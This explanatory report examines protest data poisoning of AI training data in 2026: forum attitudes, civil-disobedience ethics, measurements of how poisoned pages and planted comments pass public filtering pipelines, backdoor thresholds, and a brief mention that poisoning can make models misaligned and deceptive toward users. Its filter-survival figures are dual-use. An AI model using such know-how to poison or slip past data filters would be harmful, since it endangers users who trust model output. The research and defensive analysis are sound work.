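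Users of Poison Fountain's forum are more supportive of poisoning than people elsewhere. About one in six threads there contained doubts, while across anti-AI forums, 46.1% of threads announcing a new tool of any kind contained some scepticism.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at 43 threads with testable claims about tools that generate text or code. People in 11 of the threads said the output would pass developers' filters, while people in 16 expected the filters to remove it. The researchers' own tests later provided some support for both views.

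Reddit forums for supporters of AI had 63 posts about cloaking, poisoning or tarpits, of which 14 were critical. None of the 14 opposed using the tools in principle. Six questioned whether the tools worked, and two said that artists were free to use them. Since 60 of the 63 posts were about cloaking, this tolerance may not extend to somebody who wants to ruin a whole model.

### Are the people who discuss sabotage more hostile?

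The study found that 30.0% of posts in forums devoted to the argument over AI were toxic, compared with 4.4% in general forums. It counted a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. AI's supporters were no politer than its opponents.

Of the 2,464 people who posted about actions against AI, 27.4% had also posted something toxic, compared with 11.4% of everyone in the sample. But people who post more have more chances to do both, and nearly three-quarters of the sample had posted only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared people with similar posting habits. In the table, a figure above 1 means that people who discussed actions had higher odds of posting something toxic than others did, and a figure below 1 means lower odds.

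| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.00 |
| People who post about equally often | 1.41 |
| People who also use the same main forum | 0.69 |

Within the same forum, people who talked about actions were less likely than others to be abusive. The researchers suggest that many of these posts just pass on information about a tool, such as how to install Glaze, which gives the poster little reason to insult anybody.

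The result is reassuring about people who take an interest in these tools, but it is much weaker evidence about poisoners. Only 4.6% of the posts about actions concerned data poisoning, so artists discussing cloaks and teachers discussing detectors could account for the entire pattern. Politeness is also a poor measure of how much damage someone wants to do, as the civil statement on Poison Fountain's website shows.

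### How other people reacted

Programmers' reactions to Poison Fountain were mixed. One commenter on Hacker News looked forward to people losing trust in what language models write, while another couldn't imagine the leading developers ever giving up because of poison. On another forum, a commenter raised a more technical objection to the project's advice that website owners store its pages and reuse them. An owner who did this would give every crawler the same page, and the commenter doubted that one repeated page would poison anything. Developers also remove duplicates before training, so reusing pages would lose much of the benefit of a service that can generate a new one each time.

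Journalists treated the rabies story mainly as a joke at AI's expense. Jezebel found it very funny and "a *little* ominous", because people with political aims could use the same method. Dellinger thought DuckDuckGo was partly to blame. The company had been attracting people who disliked Google's AI, and earlier in June it had launched a browser extension that promoted its "No AI" search. The hoax therefore embarrassed one of the few search companies that made it easy to avoid AI answers.

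By August some coverage was more critical. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Chatbots already repeat nonsense, and people who depend on them would suffer first if poisoning made that worse.

Artists and campaigners for a pause in AI development share some ground with the poisoners, but neither group's position leads directly to supporting Poison Fountain. Most of the artists in the Glaze survey were worried about their livelihoods, and many objected mainly to the lack of permission and payment. Pause campaigners may share Poison Fountain's fear of human extinction, but a pause makes sense only if governments can still stop the technology, and the project's anonymous member said they can't. In Zhang and colleagues' count of tools and campaigns mentioned on Reddit, PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, came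 up only twice, both times in connection with boycotts.

Worry about AI is far more common than any of this activity. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which the Reddit study cites, half of US adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Those adults don't necessarily support sabotage, since someone worried about AI may want stricter laws, a slower pace or just a way to turn it off in a search engine. The largest anti-AI subreddit in the study received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months, while r/PoisonFountain received 306 in about four months, more than half of them from the developer.

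## Is data poisoning justified as civil disobedience?

In April 2026 three researchers at Monash University in Australia argued in The Conversation, which publishes essays by academics, that poisoning AI could count as civil disobedience. Poison Fountain's anonymous member had talked about "weapons", but their article, which Stuff republished, linked the practice to a more respectable tradition.

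Data poisoning has been compared with the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's arrest in Alabama, when tens of thousands of Black residents stayed off the buses for 13 months. It has also been compared with workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls or farm workers breaking machinery. The boycott is a better match for a data strike, since people who stay off the bus don't make it any worse for other passengers. Putting salt in the sugar is much closer to poisoning, and it's a guest rather than the hotel's owner who drinks the salty coffee.

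The Monash researchers conclude that poisoning "may constitute ethical civil disobedience" if AI companies operate with state approval in ways that affect people's rights, such as those to privacy, copyright and secure work. They also warn that people trust AI systems too much and might keep relying on a poisoned model, so the protest could add to the harms it opposes.

### What Rawls asked for

The researchers rely on the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". Their quotation omits his requirement that it be "used with due restraint and sound judgment". Rawls sets strict conditions for civil disobedience.

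In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defines civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. Protesters act openly and give fair notice, because they are addressing the majority's sense of justice. They accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and respect the legal system as a whole, and Rawls calls this fidelity to law. They should normally break the law only after ordinary political appeals, made in good faith, have failed.

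The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| Condition | Nightshade picture on an artist's own page | Anonymous feed of faulty code | False news story on a forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The tool is public, but the artist usually hides the poison | The aims are public, but the makers are anonymous | The post is public, but its author may use a pseudonym |
| Nonviolent | Yes, unless damage to a model counts | Doubtful if faulty code could injure people | Yes, unless readers come to harm by believing it |
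| Conscientious and political | Yes, if the artist wants more than to protect her income | Apparently | Unclear, since many members may just enjoy the joke |
| Within fidelity to law | Yes, if she would answer for it in court | No, while the makers stay hidden | Yes, if the author would answer for it |
| After normal appeals fail | Partly | No, because the makers think appeals are useless | No sign of an appeal |

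None of the three cases fully passes the test for civil disobedience, but the artist's comes closest. She may not need that justification, because civil disobedience is illegal by definition and the Monash researchers say the legal position of individual poisoners is unclear. If altering her own picture breaks no law, she only has to show that it's fair to other people. The same goes for the forum joke.

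Openness is the hardest condition for a poisoner to meet, since a developer who knows which pages are poisoned can delete them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, critics of Rawls point out that anti-nuclear activists who announced a plan to trespass on a military site would never get in. Some philosophers therefore accept secrecy as long as the protesters take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking US surveillance documents. An artist could wait until a model had trained on her pictures and then say that she had poisoned them. Poison Fountain's makers could also take responsibility, but so far they have remained anonymous.

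Rawls also says that civil disobedience may warn but "is not itself a threat". Nightshade is a kind of threat, since its developers want to make scraping risky. Many campaigners would defend this kind of pressure. Boycotts also pressure businesses by costing them money, and Martin Luther King came to think that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them.

### Courts and legislatures

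Rawls doesn't require protesters to exhaust every legal option before turning to civil disobedience, since in principle they could repeat an appeal forever. It is enough that the majority has proved immovable or apathetic. On his account, the fact that people with a grievance against AI companies can still sue them or campaign for new laws doesn't by itself rule out civil disobedience.

Artists can say that they have already asked companies not to use their work, through opt-outs and robots.txt files, which some crawlers ignored, and that copyright law doesn't protect a style. But an opt-out is an appeal to a company, and Rawls meant appeals to the political majority. A slow court case or a stalled bill isn't yet a refusal. The artists' best reply is that waiting adds to their losses, because a company can't easily remove a picture from a model already trained on it.

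Poison Fountain's anonymous member skipped this step for a different reason, saying that nobody can stop the technology now. The member was predicting that laws would fail, not complaining that legislators had refused to pass them. This prediction also undercuts the project, because if no government can stop the technology, poisoned web pages are unlikely to stop it either.

The kind of grievance also matters. Rawls would mostly limit civil disobedience to clear violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity, and leave most economic disputes to ordinary politics, because reasonable people can disagree about who is being wronged. Copying someone's work after she has refused permission is at least a specific act against a specific person. Mass unemployment, which the Monash researchers also mention, is harder to fit within those limits, because the case rests on forecasts and on views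 about how a society should share its wealth.

### When disobedience needn't be civil

An act can fail Rawls's test for civil disobedience without being wrong. He contrasts people who practice civil disobedience with militants, who think the majority's sense of justice is mistaken or useless, try to force a change, and may dodge the penalty. The description of militants fits Poison Fountain's makers fairly well. Rawls says militant action is sometimes justified, but he doesn't say when.

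In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), the philosopher Candice Delmas observes that few acts of disobedience, past or present, have met the standard conditions. The English suffragettes smashed windows and burned golf greens with acid. In France, more than six thousand people joined a group that vowed to destroy genetically modified crops. That group is perhaps the nearest precedent for Poison Fountain, since its members also object to a technology and spoil it at the source. Delmas calls disobedience uncivil if it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive, and argues that serious injustice can justify uncivil disobedience and even make it a duty.

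She uses the usual arguments for obeying the law to support disobedience. If fairness obliges people to do their part in a just arrangement, for example, it also obliges them not to go along with one that exploits others. An artist could argue that everyone who uses an image generator benefits from work its developer took without asking. But that argument seems to support boycotting the generator more directly than it supports poisoning it.

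Delmas doesn't excuse every act done sincerely. According to Northeastern University's page about her book, *A Duty to Resist*, "principle alone does not justify lawbreaking". A reviewer of the book notes that she refers several times to proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. The reviewer also asks who gets to start a fight on behalf of the oppressed, since the oppressed often suffer most if it goes badly. Nobody has shown that artists asked Poison Fountain to attack the models on their behalf.

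Delmas (2018) argues in *Is Hacktivism the New Civil Disobedience?* that Rawls's theory of civil disobedience fits the internet badly. Protesters can gather outside a company's headquarters, but they have no lawful equivalent online, and complaining on a personal blog is like shouting in one's living room. Poisoned pages at least reach the company, although it may not notice them.

She concludes that most online lawbreaking for a cause isn't civil disobedience and suggests other categories for it. She wrote before anyone was poisoning chatbots in protest, but two of her categories fit the practice quite well. One is guerrilla communication, which disrupts familiar messages to make people think. Her examples include a fake Lufthansa website that advertised a "Deportation Class" with no return trips. She thinks a harmless stunt of this kind needs only some political or artistic value to be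 justified. The rabies stories on r/poisonai would easily meet that standard if they stayed on the forum. They are harder to defend once a search tool repeats them to someone who can't tell they're jokes, as DuckDuckGo's did.

Poison Fountain looks more like what Delmas calls digital vigilantism, in which people who don't answer to the state set out to prevent or punish a wrong. She thinks this is mostly unjustified. It might be acceptable if it doesn't endanger or unjustifiably intimidate particular people, if the target is in fact doing wrong, and if the authorities can be expected to do nothing. Poison Fountain's supporters could argue that it meets the last two conditions. The first is difficult to meet because the service writes faulty code, and its makers can't know who will run a program based on it.

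### A weapon of the weak

Helen Nissenbaum, who helped make AdNauseam, and Finn Brunton defend a milder practice that they call obfuscation. It means producing misleading signals that resemble real ones, so that collected data is harder to use. In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, they start from an imbalance of power. Companies and governments know a great deal about ordinary people, who know little about what happens to their data. Refusing to take part is possible in theory, but it can mean going without credit, a decent choice of jobs or a social life. With obfuscation, people who can't refuse or win an open confrontation can still make trouble for those collecting their data.

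An illustrator is in a similar position, because clients won't find her if she keeps her work off the internet. Brunton and Nissenbaum's argument therefore supports her better than it supports Poison Fountain's makers, who could stop crawlers from collecting anything from their service by switching it off.

They also answer the charge that obfuscators waste other people's resources and take advantage of services they don't pay for. According to *Remain in light*, a review in Radical Philosophy, they borrow Rawls's maximin principle, which holds that the best arrangement is the one that leaves the worst-off people as well off as possible. The review finds more insight in their argument that people aren't free while others can use data about them however they please.

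Neil Chilson was less persuaded by their book in his 2018 review, *Hiding in Plain Sight*, in Issues in Science and Technology. He objects that they treat companies and governments too much alike, although "targeted advertising is not targeted killing". He also points out that the powerful use the same methods, as when pro-government bots flooded Russian protesters' hashtags with nonsense. Brunton, however, argues in The Christian Science Monitor's *How to hide your digital trail in plain sight* that governments seldom need obfuscation because they have secret police, secure communications and money.

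That answer works for hiding but not for poisoning. Secure communications don't let a government decide what a foreign chatbot tells people. A company might pay for thousands of pages that favour its products. If anything, the strong are better placed to poison at scale. Protesters who treat poisoning as normal may also make it harder to condemn when others do it.

Brunton and Nissenbaum concede that false signals can pollute data that is useful to society. Chilson gives the example of a public health database. For AI, the nearest equivalent is Common Crawl, an archive also used by people who have never trained a commercial model.

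### "It's my own picture"

The simplest defence is that artists may do as they like with their own work, and that a company which takes it without permission is to blame for any harm it suffers as a result. The Australian media researchers Thomson and Angus come close to this when they describe data poisoning as a possible "innovative solution to an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". Even the police accept altering images to frustrate AI. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces a tool that subtly alters pictures to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material.

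Some data poisoning involves no falsehood. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, reports that some fan fiction writers have deliberately written sexually explicit stories to poison training data. Readers get the kind of story they came for, but a company that wants a family-friendly chatbot has to filter these stories out.

The defence is strongest when only the taker suffers, like the lunch thief in Zhao's hot sauce comparison. But an AI company is more like a thief who serves the stolen lunch to customers, who may not know where it came from. An image generator poisoned with Nightshade gives its customers a teapot instead of a dragon, which is annoying but easy to spot. People who ask a poisoned chatbot for code or medical advice may not notice that anything is wrong.

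The argument also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Poison Fountain's pages aren't the website owner's own work, because someone else's software generates them for crawlers to collect. A hoax on Reddit is on another company's site, and WKNA49 showed how easily a third party can repeat such a hoax without its jokes.

### Harmless or useless?

Some researchers won't release poisoned data even to study it, because it could harm strangers. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) examines how poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do scientific research. The team kept its data behind a password and built a tool to imitate a public release, which they thought was the only ethical way to run a realistic test.

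Protesters can reply that AI already harms strangers, and that any strike inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a legal strike by ambulance workers may do far more damage than minor vandalism. But people know when ambulances are on strike and can make other arrangements, whereas users of a poisoned model get no warning. Openly labelling the poisoned data would be fairer to them, but developers could then filter it out.

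Other critics think poisoning does too little to count as resistance. In *AI poisoning*, an October reply to the Monash article, the Polish digital humanities writer Marcin Wilkowski (2026) argues that artists' tools protect only the people who know about them and that companies adapt to each new trick. He also discusses attacks that take over a user's conversation with a chatbot, and doubts that they belong in any noble tradition of protest. He writes that AI threatens creative workers because it keeps getting better and more efficient, and that small attacks don't change that. In his view, an effective campaign would have to make AI useless in at least the most critical applications.

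His standard shows why the objections about harm and futility are hard to answer together. The most critical applications are the ones where failure would hurt the most people. Poisoners who point out that their doses are tiny answer the harm objection well but make their protest look futile, while those who promise to break the models answer the futility objection but make the harm harder to defend.

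There are two ways around this problem. One is to impose a cost that only the developer bears, as Nightshade's makers intend, but this works only if the developer finds the poison before users do. The other is to value the protest as a statement. Brunton and Nissenbaum defend even the "mere gesture" of registering refusal. But a gesture needs an audience, so this defense suits a forum full of jokes or an artist who talks publicly about Nightshade better than it suits a hidden page of broken code.

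### If AI could kill everyone

Poison Fountain's makers say they are acting against a threat to the human species. If AI might kill everyone, some wrong answers and broken programs look minor by comparison. Delmas's Samaritan argument says that people must help others in evident danger of severe harm when they can do so without excessive risk. It seems to support data poisoning only if the danger is evident, which people dispute, and if the poisoning helps avert it.

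The supporter on Hacker News who said that worse AI gives people more time was arguing for delay, and some invented numbers show the argument's appeal. Suppose each month of delay lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, because researchers and governments use the month well. A campaign that delayed AI by a single day would then lower the chance by about one in 30,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 270,000 lives on average, a benefit few protests could match.

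If the campaign instead raised the risk by one in 30,000, the same multiplication gives 270,000 additional deaths on average. The argument therefore depends on whether a slightly worse or later model makes people safer.

Data poisoning might reduce the risks from AI. A weaker model can do less damage if it escapes control or someone misuses it, and a developer that has to clean its data more carefully may release its next model later. Investors might also put less money into a product that people trust less.

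But poisoned data can make a model unreliable without making it weak. Teaching a model about a fake baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros, doesn't make it any worse at planning a cyberattack. Training it on faulty code is more relevant, since programming is one of the abilities that worry people. Yet a model that made a few more mistakes could still be dangerous, and its mistakes might end up in the software that people use to test or monitor other models. People who fear AI because its makers can't predict its behavior should hesitate before making it less predictable.

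Delay would also be shortest for the developers with the best filters and the most money, who tend to build the most capable models. If poison held back a cautious company while a reckless one filtered it out, the reckless one would gain ground. Poison aimed only at crawlers that ignore robots.txt might mostly affect less scrupulous companies, but whether a company respects websites' rules is a poor guide to how carefully it handles dangerous models.

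A delay also helps only if people use the time. Governments that agree on a six-month pause can plan safety tests and draft laws for it. If poisoned data sets a training run back by a week, the developer may not know why, and nobody else will know about the delay. Open sabotage would at least draw attention to the danger, but it could also turn people against campaigners who want a pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that protests labelled violent are more likely to alienate the public.

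There is no evidence so far that protest poisoning has delayed any advanced model. The argument from extinction risk can justify acting on a tiny chance of success, but only for someone with good reason to think poisoning is more likely to succeed than to make things worse. Poison Fountain's makers have not publicly given such a reason.

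## How much protest poison reaches training data: measurements from 2026

Poisoned pages can't delay or spoil a model unless they get into its training data. Protesters on Reddit disagreed about whether developers' filters would remove them, and until 2026 nobody had tested the text and code tools that protesters use. Zhang and colleagues tested these tools in the same November 2026 paper in which they studied the Reddit arguments. They collected 2,000 pages from Poison Fountain in August, ran them through public filters, and searched a web archive for pages from Poison Fountain and from crawler traps.

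### How faulty the pages are

Three of the researchers read a random sample of 322 pages. They counted a page as defective if it contained a false fact, broken logic, a software function that doesn't exist, or a real function used wrongly. By majority vote, 219 pages (68.0%) were defective. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. The three readers agreed almost completely.

Some of the defects would do little harm. One page refers to Python 3.20, a version of the programming language that doesn't exist, and another scrambles a few words in otherwise fluent text. Other defects are worse, such as code that throws away the list it should save. The readers found no defect in nearly a third of the pages, so a model could learn from those as it would from any ordinary page.

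### Why faulty code passes

The StarCoder2 pipeline, which prepares source code for training, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of a sample of real code from GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Filtering barely lowered the share of defective files, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

The pipeline removes near-copies, files that a program generated automatically, and files that don't look like normal code. Poison Fountain's files look normal, and 99.7% of them follow the rules of their programming language. For example, a planted mistake might make a shop's program send payment reminders to customers who have paid instead of those who haven't. The file would be the same length as a correct one and use nearly the same words, so a filter couldn't find the mistake without determining what the program was for.

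Developers have to filter billions of files and pages, so they rely on checks that take a computer a fraction of a second, such as counting words or looking for repetition.

Even checking whether each function exists would not have helped much. Among Python files that used the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's referred to something the library doesn't contain, compared with 3.8% of real files.

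The 93.6% figure assumes that somebody has put Poison Fountain's code in a public repository, where StarCoder2 gets its files. Poison Fountain itself sends the code to crawlers as web pages. At least one protest tool does upload poisoned code to GitHub, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of that code gets into training data.

### Why the results for text vary so much

For text, the researchers reproduced the pipelines behind the public datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. The table shows how much of each kind of page remained after processing.

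| Pages | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Two of the pipelines kept Poison Fountain's text more often than the average web page, mainly because the text is in English. These pipelines discard pages in other languages, and only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Among the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%.

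A single rule accounted for 97.2% of the removals. It responds to the format of technical documentation, which most of Poison Fountain's text imitates, so the low figures did not mean that a pipeline had detected the poison. The same rule removed real documentation even more often. A developer who relied on FineWeb's pipeline to keep out Poison Fountain would also lose nearly every genuine manual.

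FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the text pages the researchers had read, and 23 of those (85.2%) were defective. Before filtering, 69.6% were defective, but with so few pages the difference could be due to chance.

Quality classifiers were no better at detecting the poison. The DCLM-baseline classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Another classifier, trained to recognise educational pages, gave Poison Fountain's text slightly higher scores than FineWeb's.

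The researchers then tried three published attacks that other teams had shown to work on models. The poisoned documents and their clean originals survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. So the filters have trouble with other attacks besides Poison Fountain. But all four pipelines are public, and AI companies use their own, which outsiders can't test.

### What the crawlers stored

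Generated pages can affect training data only if a crawler collects them. Zhang and colleagues found eight web addresses that Reddit users said were serving pages generated by a tool. They looked up each address in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 and inspected the stored pages. The archive contained generated pages from three of the addresses, totaling 564 different documents. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from a trap built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain.

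The tools' makers run all three addresses. Poison Fountain is meant to spread through other people's websites, but the only independent site on the list that used it had no record in Common Crawl. Owners who joined without announcing it on Reddit wouldn't be on the list, so there may be other, unidentified pages.

Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 pages that Iocaine generated on two websites run by its developer. Zhang and colleagues left these out of the 564 because none of the Reddit posts mentioned the two sites.

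Being in Common Crawl doesn't put a page in a training set. To see whether any of the pages had reached one, the researchers searched part of FineWeb, a training set that anyone can download. FineWeb includes crawls only up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, but Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages by then. The researchers searched the more than 443 million documents that FineWeb took from two of the crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Its text was nonsensical, with something to do with the Red Sox and the Dutch that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

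One page is about what the filtering tests predict. The crawl it came from contained 34 of the captured Nepenthes pages, and FineWeb's pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so the expected number kept is 1.02.

The same search wouldn't work for Poison Fountain, because every mistake the researchers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 pages. Searching the web for one of them would find only the page it came from. The text that did recur was genuine material, such as standard software licences, which also appears on thousands of pages that aren't poisoned.

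AI companies also run their own crawlers, separate from Common Crawl, and don't publish what the crawlers have stored. Those crawlers could have fetched thousands of Poison Fountain's pages or none.

### How many pages would survive

Multiplying the number of stored pages by the survival rate gives a rough estimate of how many would end up in a dataset built from those six months of crawls. For Nepenthes and the blogger's trap, the table uses the rates Zhang and colleagues measured on the archived pages. Only four of Poison Fountain's 14 stored pages were text, too few to give a rate, so the table uses the rate for the pages collected in August. For Iocaine, it uses the rate for pages the researchers generated on their own computer.

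| Source | Stored | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Nepenthes | 495 | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Blogger's trap | 55 | 38 | 35 | No rate given |
| Iocaine developer's sites | 4,353 | 0 | 165 | 0 |

Poison Fountain's other ten stored pages were code. All ten passed StarCoder2's filters, but that pipeline wouldn't have collected them from a web archive. Even counting them, Poison Fountain's total is at most 12.

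In the 2025 backdoor experiment, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. Poison Fountain's two surviving text pages are under 1% of that number, and even 12 pages would be about 5%. If every participating website contributed as much text as the developer's own address, getting 250 pages through filtering in six months would take about 125 websites with C4's filters or about 480 with FineWeb's.

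The 232 pages in the C4 column couldn't plant a backdoor the way those 250 documents did, even though the counts are close, because they share no trigger. Most are babble from crawler traps. They are also a tiny amount for degrading a model generally, about one document in 14 million in a collection the size of Olmo 3's final mix.

Nobody has trained a model on these tools' output to measure the effect, and Zhang and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. The closest evidence comes from researchers who trained models on poison they wrote themselves.

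### Planting text on other people's pages

Someone without a website could try leaving comments on other people's sites. In the July 2026 study that broke the chance of success into three factors, Graf and colleagues used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate how often such comments would get into training data. To avoid harming any live site, they simulated the planting by replacing real comments with their own text in stored copies of web pages.

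They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and processed them with the tools used for Olmo 3.

| What has to happen | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a place for comments | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% |

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The result, 0.13%, means about one attempt in 750 would succeed on pages picked at random. Filtering caused much of the loss. Rules about a page's form let through 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier let through 47.1% of the rest. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The team also had an AI model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't rise significantly.

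Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 data, which is 0.067% of documents. But a campaign would reach 0.13% only if it tried every page in the archive. Getting 250 documents through would take about 186,000 attempts, most of them on pages that don't accept comments. The team thinks automated commenting could make that many attempts. A group of 100 volunteers working by hand would have to try 1,860 pages each.

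The estimate could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored copy doesn't show. It also relies on one pipeline, and Zhang and colleagues found that the survival rate of the same text could range from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline. Depending on how strict its filters are, a developer might let in almost no comments or far more than Graf and colleagues estimate.

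HALFLIFE can also rule out a poisoning method. The team examined more than a million ad slots on stored pages to see whether poison could get in through online ads, and found no text ads. Most slots were empty because the ads load only when someone opens the page in a browser.

### What the planted text does to a model

Graf and colleagues also mixed their text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, directly into the training data for models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then gave each model pairs of statements that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the statement with the planted preference. An unpoisoned model did so 51% to 57% of the time.

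The researchers tested each model again after instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning, on ordinary chat and safety examples with no poison. The table shows how much the poison raised the score when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
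| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

All five models picked up the preference about equally well, but instruction tuning then removed most of it from the larger ones. That is encouraging, because the chatbots people use have all had this kind of training. But the experiment doesn't explain why the larger models lost more of the preference. It also measured which statement a model assigned a higher probability, not what the model would say to a customer who asked about cars.

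A smaller dose, 0.001% of the tokens, still raised the largest model's score by 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after instruction tuning. That dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering test. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 10,000 comments into a dataset would take more than 7 million attempts. So the 250-document figure is also far too low as an estimate of the effort this kind of poisoning would need.

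### Checking the source instead of the text

Because filters can't distinguish true pages from false ones, both teams suggest using provenance (where a page came from). Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the rest of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A developer could also compare copies of a page from different months and be more suspicious of new comments.

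Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could more simply read the public forums where protesters announce addresses, and block any address posted there. Protesters had announced all three of the addresses found in Common Crawl this way, so blocking them would have removed all 564 documents without anyone having to judge whether a sentence was true. This method wouldn't catch a website that joined Poison Fountain quietly, because the poisoned pages appear under that site's own address.

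Provenance checks also exclude some good data. For example, a programmers' forum that lets anyone post may still contain the best available answer to an obscure question.

Developers could instead have AI models look for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions they gave their human readers. The best model agreed with the readers on 80% of pages. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, labeled 64.6% of the pages defective, close to the readers' 68.0%, but often picked different pages. The models were worst at spotting broken logic and misused functions, which requires reading the whole page. More capable models might do better, but running one over billions of pages costs far more than counting words.

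Some developers already have models rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. Strings of random characters, similar to the gibberish in the 250-document experiment, survived in only 1.2% of rewritten documents, while false claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting might therefore remove much of the babble from crawler traps, but it would probably leave many of Poison Fountain's fluent mistakes in place.

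### What AI companies disclose

Companies have published little about whether they do any of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl and from the company's own crawler, and gives August 2026 as the latest collection date. The model's raw data could therefore have included some of the pages Zhang and colleagues found. OpenAI says it removed duplicates and filtered the data for quality and safety, but doesn't mention poisoning or checking whether text is true.

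OpenAI uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites to exclude whole domains that repeatedly infringe copyright from its training data. It could presumably block known sources of poison in the same way, and may already do so.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, Anthropic's own crawler and datasets from GitHub among the sources. It mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", but only as ways to remove illegal content, which doesn't include a faulty sorting program.

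A California law also requires developers to say whether they cleaned or processed their datasets and for what purpose, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI answers in one sentence that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. Other developers may not say much more. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expected many of them to follow OpenAI and Anthropic.

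Companies have a good reason not to publish details of their defences, since protesters could use them to get round those defences. So the lack of detail isn't evidence that companies do nothing. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* does quote Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

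Secrecy about sources is harder to defend on those grounds. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) found that most developers named Common Crawl in their EU summaries without saying which monthly crawls they had used, and that none listed the specific websites they had crawled. If a company named the crawls, outsiders could work out which of the 564 documents could have been in its raw data. They would still need to see the filtered dataset, as they can with FineWeb, to know whether any were left.

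## When protest poisoning endangers users or makes models unsafe

The most dangerous faults in a model are the ones people don't notice until they have acted on them. A chatbot that was right about everything except the safe dose of one medicine would keep its users' trust and might kill somebody. One that answered every third question with gibberish would be a worse model but less dangerous, because people would stop using it.

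Small faults can also add up. Suppose 100 million people each ask a chatbot one medical question a year, and poisoning makes one extra answer in 100,000 dangerously wrong. A thousand people a year would get dangerous advice, though no single user would notice that the chatbot had become less reliable.

Poison could make a model misaligned as well as less accurate. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving users or encouraging them to hurt themselves. In some experiments, training on faulty code or wrong answers was enough to cause misalignment, and Poison Fountain generates both.

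### False medical advice

In the best-known experiment on medical data poisoning, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted AI-generated medical misinformation in The Pile, a public collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes this as a simulated attack, so no patient used a chatbot that the team had poisoned.

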